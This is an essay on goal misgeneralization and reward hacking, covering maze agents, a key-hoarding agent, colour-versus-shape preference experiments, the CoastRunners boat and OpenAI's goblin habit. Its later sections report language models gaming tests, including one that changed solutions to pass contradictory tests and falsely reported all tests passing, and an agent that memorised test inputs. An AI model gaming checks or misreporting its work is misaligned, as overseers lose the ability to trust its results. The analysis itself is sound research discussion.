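The philosophers' characters want strange things for their own sake, but a network can represent cheese without wanting it, just as a person who dislikes cheese can know where it is in the fridge. The blog post by Turner and colleagues treated channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. A reader thought the channel more likely to encode only a belief about where the cheese was, and changing that belief would also change where the mouse went.

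One of the team replied that "motivation" was shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the agent towards a target that normally tracks the cheese. On this view, changing where the agent takes the cheese to be is one way to change its motivation. Any motivation must eventually break down into parts that do not look like motivations, so a single channel can look like a mere record of position and still be part of one. Another reply was that different cheese channels seem to promote cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions, which would be surprising if they all fed a single neutral map.

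I think an experiment with what the researchers call a *cheese vector* partly supports the reader's interpretation of these channels. The vector is the network's activations on a maze with the cheese minus its activations on the same maze without it. When Mini and colleagues subtracted this vector as the mouse walked through the maze, the mouse became much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and it often behaved just as it did when the cheese was absent. Adding the vector had no effect. It should have made the mouse keener if the vector represented a desire for cheese, but would do little if the vector represented the sight of cheese, since the mouse could already see it. The vector also worked in other mazes if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, which again suggests that the vector represents a place.

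The pull may be easier to find nearer the end of the computation. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), a follow-up study of the same network, found that many channels in the last convolutional layer (the last layer that still processes the maze as a picture) each favour a move in one direction. When the cheese is in its old block, these channels favour moves that lead to it. When it is elsewhere, they often favour moves towards the corner instead. The mouse goes in the direction that the channels together favour most. Turner and colleagues had expected something like this from *shard theory*, their view that training produces several motivations, activated by different situations, instead of a single goal.

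The mouse seems to treat the corner as an end, not just as a means of getting cheese. During training, going to the corner was useful because the cheese was there. A person who keeps going to a certain shelf for cheese stops once he sees the cheese on the table. The mouse often still goes to the corner when it can see that the cheese has moved. It also tends towards the corner when the maze has no cheese, and there is no other apparent benefit to going there.

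The mouse's behavior is not quite enough to show that it values the corner for its own sake. Someone who drives towards the office on a Saturday by mistake has no further purpose in going there, but he doesn't value the office for its own sake. He is following a habit, and habits tend to be strongest in familiar situations. The mouse's behavior resembles this, since it pursues cheese most reliably when the cheese is near where cheese used to be.

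One could also describe the mouse as valuing both the corner and the cheese as ends. If it valued every step spent near the corner and gave the cheese a fixed extra value, it might make longer detours near the corner than elsewhere. The experiments do not rule this out. They support the claim that the corner is no longer a means to the cheese and is an end in Dung's thin sense, in which attributing a goal means describing a pattern in behaviour. They don't show whether the mouse's wanting involves anything more than the push.

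### The agent that collected too many keys

The second game seems closer to a familiar human failing. Langosco and colleagues built a maze containing keys and locked chests. When the agent reaches a key, the key goes into its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. When the agent reaches a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens and uses up one key. Only opening a chest earns a reward.

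The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. With three keys and six chests, for example, the agent can open only three chests, so each key brings one reward and all of them are worth collecting. The researchers reversed the proportions in the test. With six keys and three chests, three of the keys are useless, and fetching them delays the reward.

The agent still regularly went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the inventory display, which it already had, while chests stayed shut. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

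The researchers suggest that training favoured collecting keys because keys give more frequent feedback than chests. Keys earn no reward themselves, but the critic can learn that an agent holding a key will usually open a chest soon, and training then strengthens the moves that led to the key.

The agent that hoarded keys resembles a miser, but the comparison fails in several ways. A miser first wants money for what it can buy and ends up wanting it for its own sake. Langosco and colleagues similarly describe the agent as having learned an objective that was only instrumentally useful.

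The agent uses up a key each time it opens a chest. An agent that wanted to have keys should avoid chests, so at most this one wants to pick keys up. It may open some chests only in passing, since touching one is enough, but it could not have earned its reward in training without opening chests.

Unlike a miser, who knows what he owns and does not reach for a picture of his coins, the agent tried to collect the keys in the display, which showed the keys it already had. This suggests that it learned something much simpler, such as moving towards anything that looks like a key.

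It is also unclear whether a means ever *became* an end for this agent. The miser once wanted the things that money buys, and his own attitudes changed. In the maze, the designers wanted open chests, and keys were a means to their goal. The network may never have treated a key as a way of opening a chest. A rule such as "go to any key within reach, and touch a chest when holding one" would have done well throughout training. The rule doesn't compare the number of keys with the number of chests left, because training never required it. In a maze with too many keys, an agent following this rule would appear to hoard them.

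Another possible explanation is that the agent still wants keys only as a means of opening chests. People who have lived through a famine sometimes stockpile food long after it has become plentiful. They want the food in order to eat, but they stockpile it because they still expect a shortage. An agent trained where keys were scarce might similarly collect them for chests it will never find.

Two further experiments could help to separate these accounts. The first would put the agent in a maze that has keys but visibly no chests. A stockpiler that could register the lack of chests should lose interest in the keys, while a miser would keep collecting them. An agent that merely moves towards key shapes would also continue, but a second experiment could distinguish it from a miser by adding pictures of keys that the agent cannot collect. The chases after the inventory display are a small, accidental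 version of this second experiment, and they are evidence against the miser account.

The mouse is a more plausible example than the key collector of an agent that wants something odd for its own sake, because it goes to the corner even when the cheese is plainly elsewhere. A crude rule or an outdated precaution would explain the key collector's behaviour at least as well as a love of keys would.

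### Training on the most revealing levels

Both agents learned their habits because training contained too few levels in which the habit reduced their reward. *Minimax regret* training, the adversarial method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied, searches for such levels automatically. It aims to minimise the policy's worst-case regret, which is the most reward the policy misses on any level.

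In practice, the adversary keeps a limited store of levels and updates it throughout training. The simpler of the two methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested alternates between these steps:

1. Generate a batch of new levels, estimate the current policy's regret on each, and keep the levels with the highest regret in the store.
2. Train the policy on levels from the store, then update their regret estimates, so that levels the policy has mastered make way for others.

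The other method also makes small random changes to stored levels and keeps the altered versions if their regret is high.

A short proof shows that regret-based training works in the ideal case. A policy can observe which level it is in, so some policy plays every level perfectly and has no regret on any of them. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero. If training finds a policy whose worst-case regret is within a small amount, ε, of that minimum, its average regret can't exceed ε on any mixture of the available levels, including any it encounters after training. A policy that kept giving up substantial reward to pursue the proxy would exceed this limit. The proof also assumes that the reward is correct on the revealing levels, where the proxy and the goal diverge.

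Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the methods on their own versions of the two games, setting the share of revealing levels at zero or at values from one in 100,000 to 10%. In their maze, where the cheese was usually in the top left corner, every version of regret-based training produced the intended behaviour when 1% of levels were revealing, and some versions did so with fewer. Ordinary training needed about 10%.

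The share of revealing levels below which the method failed depended on the game, the adversary and how regret was calculated, so 1% is not a general limit. The most powerful version edited levels and used exact regret, which the researchers could calculate because a program could solve their small mazes. It worked in all their games whenever the share was above zero. When there were no revealing levels, the adversary had none to select, and the standard edits could not turn an ordinary level into a revealing one. When the researchers allowed edits that could do this, the method could still prevent the failure.

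Exact regret is rarely available outside such simple games. The practical versions estimated it as the highest reward the agent had ever earned on a level minus its current reward. This worked badly for keys and chests, where the levels that exposed hoarding had ten keys and only three chests. An agent that collected keys was unlikely to open many of those chests even by luck, so its best past reward was also low and the estimated regret was small. The estimate therefore did not lead the adversary to choose the levels where hoarding did the most harm, and the version that combined it with level editing did worse than ordinary training.

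## Maze agents trained on coloured shapes

In the experiments with coins, cheese and keys, the researchers set up one proxy and watched the agent follow it. Most training is compatible with many more goals. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) calls these goals the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every goal for which the agent's actions in training were the best available. An agent that has learned to reach red crosses, for example, might be pursuing red crosses, anything red, or crosses of any colour. In May 2026 two researchers published a large experiment on which of these goals an agent acquires and whether its training history predicts that goal.

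The mazes were 8-by-8 grids in which each square had a one in five chance of being a wall. The agent saw the maze as a picture and earned its reward by reaching a goal object. In training, this object was a black, red or blue cross, plus sign, diamond or ring. Some agents trained on one object throughout, while others went through a second stage with its own goal object. Some training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that was not the goal.

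The researchers then had 298 trained agents choose between pairs of objects. They added green, circles and hollow diamonds, which had not been goals for any agent, for a total of four colours and six shapes. These make 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and every agent faced every pair. Nobody had decided whether an agent trained on red crosses ought to prefer a blue cross or a red ring, so no choice was correct, and the resulting preferences were unintended in that sense.

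### Putting the preferences on one scale

The researchers scored each agent's preferences with the Elo system, which chess players use for their ratings. Every object gets a score, V, and the probability that the agent chooses object A over object B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

If an agent's score is 300 for a red cross and 100 for a blue ring, the difference is 200, and the formula predicts that the agent will choose the cross about 76% of the time. If a green diamond scores −100, the agent should also choose the ring over the diamond about 76% of the time. Together, these two percentages imply that it should choose the cross over the diamond about 91% of the time.

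An agent is coherent in this sense if a single list of scores fits all its choices. An agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses would not be coherent. An agent could also run out of time before reaching either object, so the researchers added "no goal" as another option and set its score at zero. The average object scored below zero because agents usually pursued only a few of the 24.

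To test for coherence, the researchers calculated each agent's scores from three quarters of its pairs and used those scores to predict its choices in the remaining quarter. They predicted the preferred object correctly in 89.73% of cases, excluding pairs in which the agent chose the two objects almost equally often.

Training did not require this consistency, and an agent trained on one object without a distractor had never had to choose between two. But a simple mechanism may produce it. If a network responds to each object with a certain strength and moves towards the one that produces the stronger response, its choices will automatically fit a single scale. This is much less coherence than Gibbard imagined in his Caligula.

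### How training history shapes the preferences

An agent's preferences depended most on how salient each feature of its goal was, meaning how readily the network learned to pursue it. Shapes were generally more salient than colours, and the cross was the most salient of all. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black had little influence, probably because the walls were black too, so agents trained on black objects chose by shape.

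Early preferences also tended to last. One agent, trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, pursued crosses but still had strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds, although neither had brought it any reward in the second stage.

Finally, an established preference could prevent a new one from forming. An agent trained on a red object of another shape and then on a red cross learned to value crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Its preference for red grew stronger instead, probably because its attraction to red already led it to the new goal and it had little to gain by learning about the shape. The training records fit this explanation, since performance often dropped when the goal changed, but in some cases it didn't because the agent already pursued a feature of the new goal. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. A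 rat that has learned to expect a shock after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

The researchers built a method called *latent policy gradients* to predict such effects from an agent's training history. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates training on those:

1. All ten numbers start at the same value, slightly below zero, so the simulated agent has little inclination to pursue anything.
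2. The goal's value, v, is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the probability that the agent goes for the goal instead of doing nothing is e^v / (1 + e^v).
3. Training raises this probability by adjusting the numbers, with larger adjustments for more salient features. It stops when v reaches a fixed level, because the method also gives some credit for random behaviour.
4. If there is a second stage, it starts from the numbers that the first stage produced.

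The weights include how salient each feature is and how much training on one feature affects another. The researchers estimated these weights, the starting value and the credit for randomness by comparing the simulated preferences with the real ones. They estimated 57 settings in total and used the same values for every agent.

A simplified calculation shows how the method produces all three effects. Suppose training raises the goal's value from 0 to 100 and divides each increase between colour and shape in proportion to their salience. The researchers estimated salience at about 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. If we ignore the effects of one feature on another, the final values are as follows.

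| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 34 | 0 | 66 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 71 | 44 | 29 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 71 | 29 | 66 |

An agent that trains on the red cross second already values red at 56, which leaves only 44 points to divide, and 29 of them go to the cross. If the agent trains on the red cross first, the cross is valued at 66 and stays there. Both agents train on the same two objects, but only the one that starts with the red cross ends up preferring crosses to diamonds, while the other has the opposite preference.

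Training order had a strong effect only when the two goals shared a feature, as expected from the calculation. If the goals had been a blue diamond and a red cross, which share neither colour nor shape, the second stage could not have built on the first.

The full method predicted the preferences fairly well. The researchers measured its error by how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, with zero being perfect. The average error was 0.153 for training histories they had not used to fit the method, compared with 0.368 for guessing. Even a model that fitted a separate score to every object for every agent had an error of 0.092. Settings fitted only to agents with one stage of training also gave useful predictions for agents with two stages.

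A version that treated both stages as if they had happened at once did almost as well, with an error of 0.155. Either order explains only a small part of the differences between agents, or the method does not yet fully capture its effects. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post from 2022, suggested that training tends to select the simplest goal that succeeds. A commenter proposed looking instead at the order in which a network learns things. The blocked preference for crosses supports the commenter's idea, because the red cross was equally simple whether it came first or second.

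### The yellow gem and the red line

An earlier experiment seemed to show the opposite preference, for colour over shape. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 runs, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time.

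Other research on image recognition gave reason to expect this. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that when colour and shape each identified an object perfectly, networks learned colour in preference to shape. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) points out that a network can identify a colour from a single pixel, whereas recognising a shape is much harder.

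But the yellow-gem result is weaker than it looks. Ramanauskas and Şimşek re-examined it in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), training more than 1,000 agents. They noticed that the game shrinks its picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of large mazes, this made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. When the objects were visible, they covered only one to four pixels. So the agent often could not see the red line it supposedly rejected, and a line only one or two pixels long is too small to have much of a shape.

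Poor visibility is only part of the explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a smaller maze in which both shapes were clear and trained 100 agents on the yellow line. They changed only the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting values and the levels it trains on. Most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many preferred the line.

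The agents probably behave this way because of how a computer stores colour. An agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line from either the red or the green grid. An agent that relies on the green grid can detect a green line but not a red one, so it goes for the gem when the line is red.

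Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this idea with black backgrounds. They found that the strength of an agent's preference for a green line over a red one accounted for 56% of the variation in its choices between the yellow gem and the red line. This supports the idea but leaves much unexplained. Agents trained on a red line should have had only one grid to rely on, yet they split roughly evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

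The results of the two experiments may also conflict less than they seem to. In the coloured-shape mazes, crosses were more salient than red, but red was more salient than diamonds, so whether colour or shape was more salient depended on the particular shape. The yellow line may have combined a salient colour with a less salient shape.

*Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (Wolff and Wolff, 2022) suggests why some features are more salient than others. Wolff and Wolff trained image classifiers on combinations of colours, shapes and textures, then tested them on images in which these cues conflicted. The networks preferred features that covered more pixels. When the researchers swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the preferences reversed, and when the sizes matched, the networks had no strong preference for colour, shape or texture.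 The networks also relied less on features that varied a lot, resembled other features or were sometimes missing.

This would help explain both results, since shapes were barely visible in the original yellow-line maze, while each square in the newer mazes measured 16 by 16 pixels. It also fits the weak influence of black, the colour of the walls. But Wolff and Wolff studied classifiers, not agents that move through mazes, and the maze experiments differed in other ways too, including network design.

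One might even have expected the difference in network design to push the results the other way. The yellow-line agent used a *residual* network, which has connections that carry information past some of its layers, and the newer agents used a plainer one. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that residual networks trained to recognise colours, textures and shapes represented shape most strongly, although colour was the easiest to learn. However, an agent does not necessarily pursue the feature its network represents most strongly.

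### How arbitrary the learned goals were

The third condition is that a goal has a gerrymandered boundary. Parfit's Tuesday man meets it because he treats similar pains differently depending on whether they will fall on a Tuesday. The shape-seeking agents do not seem to meet it, since a cross looks different from a ring, and an agent that pursues crosses of every colour treats similar objects alike.

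The closest equivalent in these mazes would be a preference with an exception, such as wanting every cross except a blue one. The researchers fitted each agent's choices in two ways. The first added a value for the object's colour to a value for its shape, and the second gave each of the 24 objects its own score. Only the second could represent an exception for blue crosses. Guessing had an error of 0.368. The first method reduced this to 0.125, and the second reduced it only a little further, to 0.092. Some of that further reduction would have come from using 24 scores per agent instead of ten. Exceptions may have existed, but separate values for colour and shape explained most of the agents' choices.

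The agents that relied on one colour grid are a little stranger. An agent that uses the green grid groups yellow with green and separates both from red, even though a person might think yellow and red more alike. This boundary follows a real difference in the agent's input, though it may look arbitrary to a person. A network's design also affects which differences it picks up. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) trained networks on collages of two pictures and shifted their reliance from one picture to the other by changing only the activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input.

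Which goal an agent acquires is partly arbitrary. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek repeated the same training with different random seeds, they got agents with different preferences, some of them very unusual. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was both very skilled and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another agent, trained on a red line, capably pursued a blue line when it had to choose between blue and green. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, found that agents in a simple environment usually pursued a mixture of goals, and that their choice between them was "often inexplicable".

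The coloured-shape experiment cannot show how much chance mattered, because the researchers trained each agent with only one seed. Their method predicts what a given training history will usually produce, but a second run with the same history might produce an agent with different preferences. A preference that arises by chance can still have a natural boundary. An agent's preference for crosses is not gerrymandered just because the agent might have pursued rings if its training had gone slightly differently.

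## The racing boat that circled for points

The CoinRun and cheese agents learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to earn an incorrect reward extremely well.

The agent played CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed that a boat with a high score would race well, and they included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

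The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, timing its movements to knock over each target just as it came back. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than any boat could have scored by completing the course normally.

### Why circling pays

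To use invented numbers, suppose that completing a course takes one minute, earns 1,000 points in total and ends the game. A circle in the lagoon takes five seconds and earns 30 points, 10 for each of three targets. In a two-minute game, a boat that only circles makes 24 circles and scores 720, so finishing is better. In a ten-minute game, it makes 120 circles and scores 3,600, so circling is better. The two plans score the same in a game of just under three minutes, and raising the reward for finishing to 5,000 would only move that point to about 14 minutes.

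Many training methods also *discount* later rewards, counting them for less than immediate ones. If points lose 1% of their value for every five seconds of delay, circling forever for 30 points every five seconds is worth about 30/0.01, or 3,000 points. A 1,000-point finish after a minute is worth 1,000 × 0.99¹², or about 886. A 5,000-point finish would be worth about 4,430, which is more than circling. A designer could therefore fix this game by choosing better numbers, but only after noticing the loop.

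DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a *shaping reward*, an extra reward for intermediate steps that makes a distant goal easier to learn. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) compares the boat with a simulated cyclist from 1998 whose designers rewarded it for getting closer to a destination but not for arriving. The cyclist learned to ride around the destination indefinitely, collecting reward on each approach. Designers can prevent this by deducting the same amount whenever the agent moves away, so that a full circle yields no net reward.

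Unlike the CoinRun agent, which earned nothing by running past the coin, the boat earned more under its training reward by circling the lagoon than by racing. We don't need inductive bias to explain why training favoured circling, because the designers had written a reward that favoured it.

The remedies differ too. Moving the coin in a few training levels taught the CoinRun agents to look for it, but more varied courses would not have taught the boat to race as long as it earned points by hitting targets. OpenAI suggested training the boat's agent to imitate human players, most of whom would try to finish, or asking people to judge some of its runs.

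### When a proxy is hackable

Researchers also call specification gaming *reward hacking*. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J_true(π) for the true reward that a policy π earns on average, and J_proxy(π) for its average reward under the proxy. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

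J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′).

The policy π scores strictly higher than π′ on the proxy reward but strictly lower on the true reward. In CoastRunners, π circles the lagoon and π′ finishes the race.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose its owner values each room at 1. If the robot earns 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, this proxy reward is incomplete but safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy and lower for the owner. If the robot earns only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

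Safe proxies of this sort are fragile. Suppose the robot can also choose its probability of cleaning each room. It could then raise the probability for the attic by 0.1 and lower it for the kitchen by 0.5. The first proxy would rise by 0.1, but the value to the owner would fall by 0.4.

The general reason is geometric. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. The proxy and the true reward use different weights, so the direction of policy change that raises one fastest may not be the direction that raises the other fastest. If the directions differ, some small change raises one reward and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues proved that, when every probabilistic policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value.

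Useful unhackable proxies do exist for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result to require that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each situation) do not all lie on one line.

The definition is very strict, because a single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, and training might never find that pair. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out that knowing a proxy is hackable doesn't tell us whether the resulting agent will do good or harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes testing the outcome instead. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some ordinary policy, and counts an agent as hacking if optimising the proxy earns it less true reward than that policy does. If ordinary human play is the standard, the boat counts as hacking under this test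 too, since people generally finish the race.

### Whether the boat wants points

The closest parallel to the boat in philosophy may be a man Rawls (1999) imagines in *A Theory of Justice*. The man's only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. He is intelligent and supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee.

Rawls held that a person's good depends on the plan of life he would choose after reflecting carefully with full information. He also thought that people generally enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more when the activity is more complex. The grass counter is an exception, and Rawls used him to show that the definition of a person's good does not depend on this tendency. Rawls would first look for another explanation, such as a neurotic wish to avoid people, which would make the counting a means to something else.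 But if the man really enjoys counting grass and nothing else, and nobody can feasibly change him, then counting grass is good for him.

Bruckner (2016), in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, adds that satisfying such a desire makes a person's life go better only if he could explain what he sees in it. Someone who watches sunsets for their colours meets this condition, unlike someone who watches them purely from habit. The boat could not give an explanation either, but Bruckner's condition concerns what is good for someone, and an agent might pursue something that does it no good.

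Both the boat and the grass counter repeat a trivial activity, but the man has abilities far beyond counting and uses them to support himself while he counts. The boat did nothing comparable to make sure it could keep circling in the lagoon. The paperclip maximizer differs from the boat even more. Their main similarity is that the maximizer, too, might result from a well-meaning designer's mistake about the goal.

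Training strengthened whatever raised the boat's score, but this does not show that the boat wanted points. A trained policy can act without any reward, so the boat may have been pursuing the targets themselves, or following a routine of turning at a certain rate in a certain place. Its good timing is some evidence that it responded to the targets, although a fixed rhythm would have worked equally well if they always returned after the same interval.

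Experiments could separate these possibilities. Researchers could delay the targets' return and see whether the boat adjusted, or remove the targets and see whether it kept circling. They could also stop awarding points for the targets, without training the boat further. The boat might then eventually leave if it tracked its score, but it would stay if it simply pursued targets. OpenAI's account doesn't describe any such tests.

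*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions. One is that the agent generalises perfectly to new environments, and the CoinRun agent shows that this assumption can fail badly.

The boat might also want nothing at all. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that, on Dennett's view, no observer-independent fact settles whether it does. But "it pursues the targets" describes the boat well, because it explains the choice of lagoon, the timing and the indifference to fire. That is enough for a goal in Dung's thin sense, though it does not show that the boat feels anything like the grass counter's enjoyment.

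### Stronger agents and faulty rewards

One agent's behavior isn't enough to tell whether a more capable agent would have raced properly. Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, expects more capable systems to be harder to align with what people want. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early test of how capability affects reward hacking.

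The researchers used the Atari game Riverraid and simulations of road traffic, a government's response to COVID-19 and insulin treatment for diabetes. They wrote nine faulty rewards for these environments and paired each with a true reward, used only for evaluation. Some of the faulty rewards gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others replaced the intended measure with a different one, such as average speed instead of commuting time. One measured traffic speed only near a junction.

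The researchers made agents more or less capable mainly by changing the size of their networks, which differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulation. In separate tests, they trained agents for longer, gave them finer control over a car's acceleration, or gave them better information about infections.

In five of the nine cases, larger networks got less true reward. In four of those, the drop was abrupt because agents above a certain size adopted a different strategy. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*.

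One transition occurred in a task where cars join a highway. The researchers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let the cars they controlled merge, which slowed the traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped those cars on the ramp. To see how stopping them could raise the reward, suppose that nine cars are on the highway and one is waiting. If it merges, all ten might travel at 50 km/h. If it stays on the ramp, it never finishes its commute, but the other nine travel at 60 km/h and the average speed of all ten is 54.

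The diabetes case is less clearly a failure. Larger networks were better at reducing the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, which was what the reward measured. They did worse on the true reward, the patient's expected cost, because they used more insulin. The researchers put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. A patient who cared more about health than money might prefer the larger network.

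In the other four cases, larger networks did not reduce the true reward. In one Riverraid case, agents were rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, which also raised their scores because the game gives points for passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, found a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

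The researchers chose which rewards to write, so the proportion of five in nine does not estimate how often faulty rewards cause trouble in general. But the faults were not always obvious. In most cases the proxy and the true reward remained positively correlated even in trained agents' behaviour. The researchers also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with a trusted agent's. Every detector they reported did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

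The larger agents also had no way to discover what the researchers really wanted. Training never rewarded it and nobody told them, so being more capable could only help them earn the reward they had.

### Language models that know the instructions

Language models provide a different test because people can describe the goal to them in words. The boat has become a standard comparison for models that do what their training rewards but not what it was meant to teach, as in Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024).

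*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks in one set. However, newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found the opposite trend. They asked agents to write programs ranging from a small data parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set that combined those features. All the models scored almost perfectly on the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, but every model still scored lower on them than on the visible ones. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

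Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which probably overstates how much hacking there is. An honest programmer who gets each feature right but makes mistakes in combining them would also show a gap. Some of the advantage of stronger models may therefore come from better programming rather than from following the instructions more faithfully.

*ImpossibleBench* avoids this difficulty, since no amount of skill lets a model satisfy both a test and instructions that contradict it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) used similar tasks and found that recent models behaved very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, and reported the contradictory test in 238 of them. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its attempts, changing its solution to satisfy the bad test and reporting that all the tests had passed. Such large differences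 between capable models suggest that training matters as well as capability.

Experiments that vary the training support this. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models and better rewards both reduced hacking, but the largest model trained with the better reward still had a hacking rate of 11.9%. *SimHack* (2026) measured how far into training a model first hacked in at least half of its attempts. The same starting model could reach that point at very different times depending on the training set-up, and a model that hacked more at the outset sometimes took longer to reach it.

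## The goblins in ChatGPT

The racing boat's reward was the game's score, and anyone who watched it circle could see what had gone wrong. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT picked up an odd habit from a reward whose flaw nobody had noticed. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures so often in their answers, mostly as metaphors.

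OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

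### Tracing the habit to a reward

A bigger rise came with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated in responses that used ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Users could choose a personality, which placed a set of instructions, called a *system prompt*, before the conversation. The Nerdy prompt instructed the model to be a playful, wise mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so on average they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. If the model had simply picked up an internet fashion, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

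A request for playfulness partly explains the goblins, but not why they became more common from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected that its training was the cause and used Codex, its coding tool, to compare the model's answers to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

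That percentage measures how widespread the bias was, but not how strong it was. The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of the words, because an answer that mentions a goblin may be more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness.

### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But it tracked the model's answers during training and found that mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. To use invented numbers, if the rate with the prompt rose from 2% to 20%, the rate without it might have risen from 0.02% to 0.2%.

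The goblin case combines the boat's kind of failure with the CoinRun agent's. The reward was at fault, as with the boat, because it was higher for goblins when the model had the Nerdy prompt. Like the CoinRun agent, the model also carried the behaviour into new situations, in this case conversations without the prompt, where that reward did not apply and nobody had meant to encourage goblins.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could strengthen the habit:

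1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The model uses that word more often in the answers it produces during training.
4. Some of these answers become data for *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate examples.
5. The model becomes still more likely to use the word.

A small bias can have a large effect in such a loop. Suppose that 1% of answers mention a goblin, and that those answers are twice as likely as others to end up in the next round of training data. If each new model copies the proportion in its data, the rate goes from 1% to about 2%, then 4%, and reaches 24% after five rounds. If the designers then remove the bias but keep reusing the model's answers, the rate stays at 24% until they also clean the data.

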